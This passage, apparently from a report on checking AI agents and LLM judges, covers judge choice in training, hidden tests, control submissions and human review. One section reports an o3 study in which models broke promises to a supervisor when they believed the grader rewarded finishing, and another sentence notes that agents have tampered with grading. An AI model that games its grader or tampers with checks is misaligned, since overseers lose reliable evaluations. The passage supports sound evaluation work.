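| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |

The difference between the best and worst judges is about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. On the science questions, the scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406.

Oddly, GPT-4o-mini did best here after doing so badly for Mahmoud and colleagues. One possible reason is that it also graded the HealthBench answers, so it may have given high scores to a model trained to suit its grading. Liu and colleagues found similar rankings when they regraded the answers with a judge from another company, which makes this less likely. The judging methods also differed, with Liu and colleagues' judges giving each answer one overall rating and Mahmoud and colleagues' judges marking every criterion.

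Training with several of the judges also made the model's answers longer. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of answers that reached a limit of about 4,000 characters rose from 4% before training to 97% after. A penalty for length fixed this. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314, on a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions.

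### Models that follow the grader

Training on a score may also teach a model to pursue the grader's preferences in general. Whenever the grader rewards helpful work, such a model behaves the same way as one trying to help its users, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

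| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. When the later version believed honesty would earn the reward, it kept its promise nearly every time, so testing it only under that condition would have made it look very trustworthy. Sensitivity to the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend varied by test.

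This is strong evidence that these versions of o3 responded to what they believed about the grader. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, since those also go through safety training. The results come from a single training run, so they don't show how often other runs would have the same effect.

### Hidden checks and control submissions

A hidden check is one that the agent can't see and gets no feedback from while it works or trains. Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping some test inputs for the final evaluation, and Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, gives similar advice. Neither source measures how well this works, but other studies show that hidden checks can reveal problems. In the study by Stroebl and colleagues, the larger set of tests exposed the false accepts. In the medical training with GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's scores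 rose until the end of training, while the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

Hidden checks become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries 20 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best hidden score, that score has become a target too. Hidden tests will also miss the same problems as visible tests if both are based on the same incomplete requirements. The database would have passed any number of hidden tests that used the same predictable values. Developers also need to prevent agents from accessing grading materials, because some agents have tampered with the grading process.

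Control submissions are outputs whose quality the evaluator already knows, such as a good report with one wrong total. Running them through the scorer shows whether it gives the right verdicts. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends using them and also checking the judge against human graders. Mutation scores apply the same idea to programs that test designs.

A scorer that rejects all of 60 bad controls could still have a false-accept rate of about 5%, since a rough upper limit is 3 divided by the number of controls. If an agent succeeds once in 20 attempts, that rate would make about half of the accepted work bad. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 bad controls, all rejected, and even then the result applies only to the kinds of faults in the controls. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) reports that its grader gave the expected answer in all 241 constructed cases,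 and rightly warns that this isn't a general error rate.

Good controls can also miss scoring errors. *ProbeAgent* (2026) examined nine test environments that every agent had failed, and all nine accepted their reference solutions, so the tasks were possible. But when people inspected a random sample of 20 environments, six had a wrong expected answer or an unclear format requirement, such as exact spacing that the instructions never mentioned. A reference solution can pass such a check because it already has the right spacing. Finding these false rejects requires controls that are correct but differ from the reference.

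Controls can also track progress in the judges. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured what share of known errors automatic reviewers find in studies of public policy. The best reviewers found about 30% in early 2025 and 99% by July 2026. The 99% is for papers with a single error. The researchers measured false alarms with an older model, so it is unclear how often the newest reviewer objects to sound work.

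### Several judges and fresh human reviews

A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. For the agent whose attempts are good 5% of the time, requiring work to pass two independent checks, each with the same error rates as before, cuts the bad share of accepted work from 50% to 5%. If both checks miss the same faults, the share stays at 50%. Krentsel and colleagues make a similar argument about AI reviewers, which may all overlook a missing requirement if they work from the same brief.

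Using several judges during training has had mixed results. When Liu and colleagues averaged the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, the trained model scored 0.307 on HealthBench, below the 0.338 it reached with DeepSeek as the only judge. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. Their best combination paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to the more confident judge, and also left out disagreements. The model trained this way scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. The gain on science questions was not statistically significant.

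The medical gain may be partly luck. On the sample of 1,000 questions, training on every answer scored 0.314, leaving out 5% scored 0.330, and leaving out only 2% scored 0.273. Dropping so few answers seems unlikely to do that much harm, so results probably vary by several points from one training run to the next. The same variation could explain some of the differences between single judges. The researchers also chose the 5% setting using questions from the final test, which tends to inflate the result. Repeating each medical run several times, as they did for science, would show how much of the gain is real.

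Human reviews of new outputs can find faults that automatic methods miss. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers checked a grader's verdicts on 30 randomly chosen coding tasks, each attempted by two models. Of 58 verdicts, they rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts rejected correct work, on tasks whose descriptions left out details of the original fix. The benchmark's automatic quality tests compare models with one another, so they couldn't detect a fault that lowered every model's score equally. The sample is small, though, and the engineers could read the grader's reasoning, which may have persuaded them to accept some wrong verdicts.

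Human reviews are usually too slow to use at every step of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead has a stronger judge from another company regrade test answers every 20 steps and tracks how far the training judge's scores rise above the stronger judge's. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so people should still review a new random sample after training and estimate the correction again. With 100 reviews before training and 100 after, they would probably notice a 20-point upward shift in the training judge's scoring error, but they could easily miss a 5-point shift.
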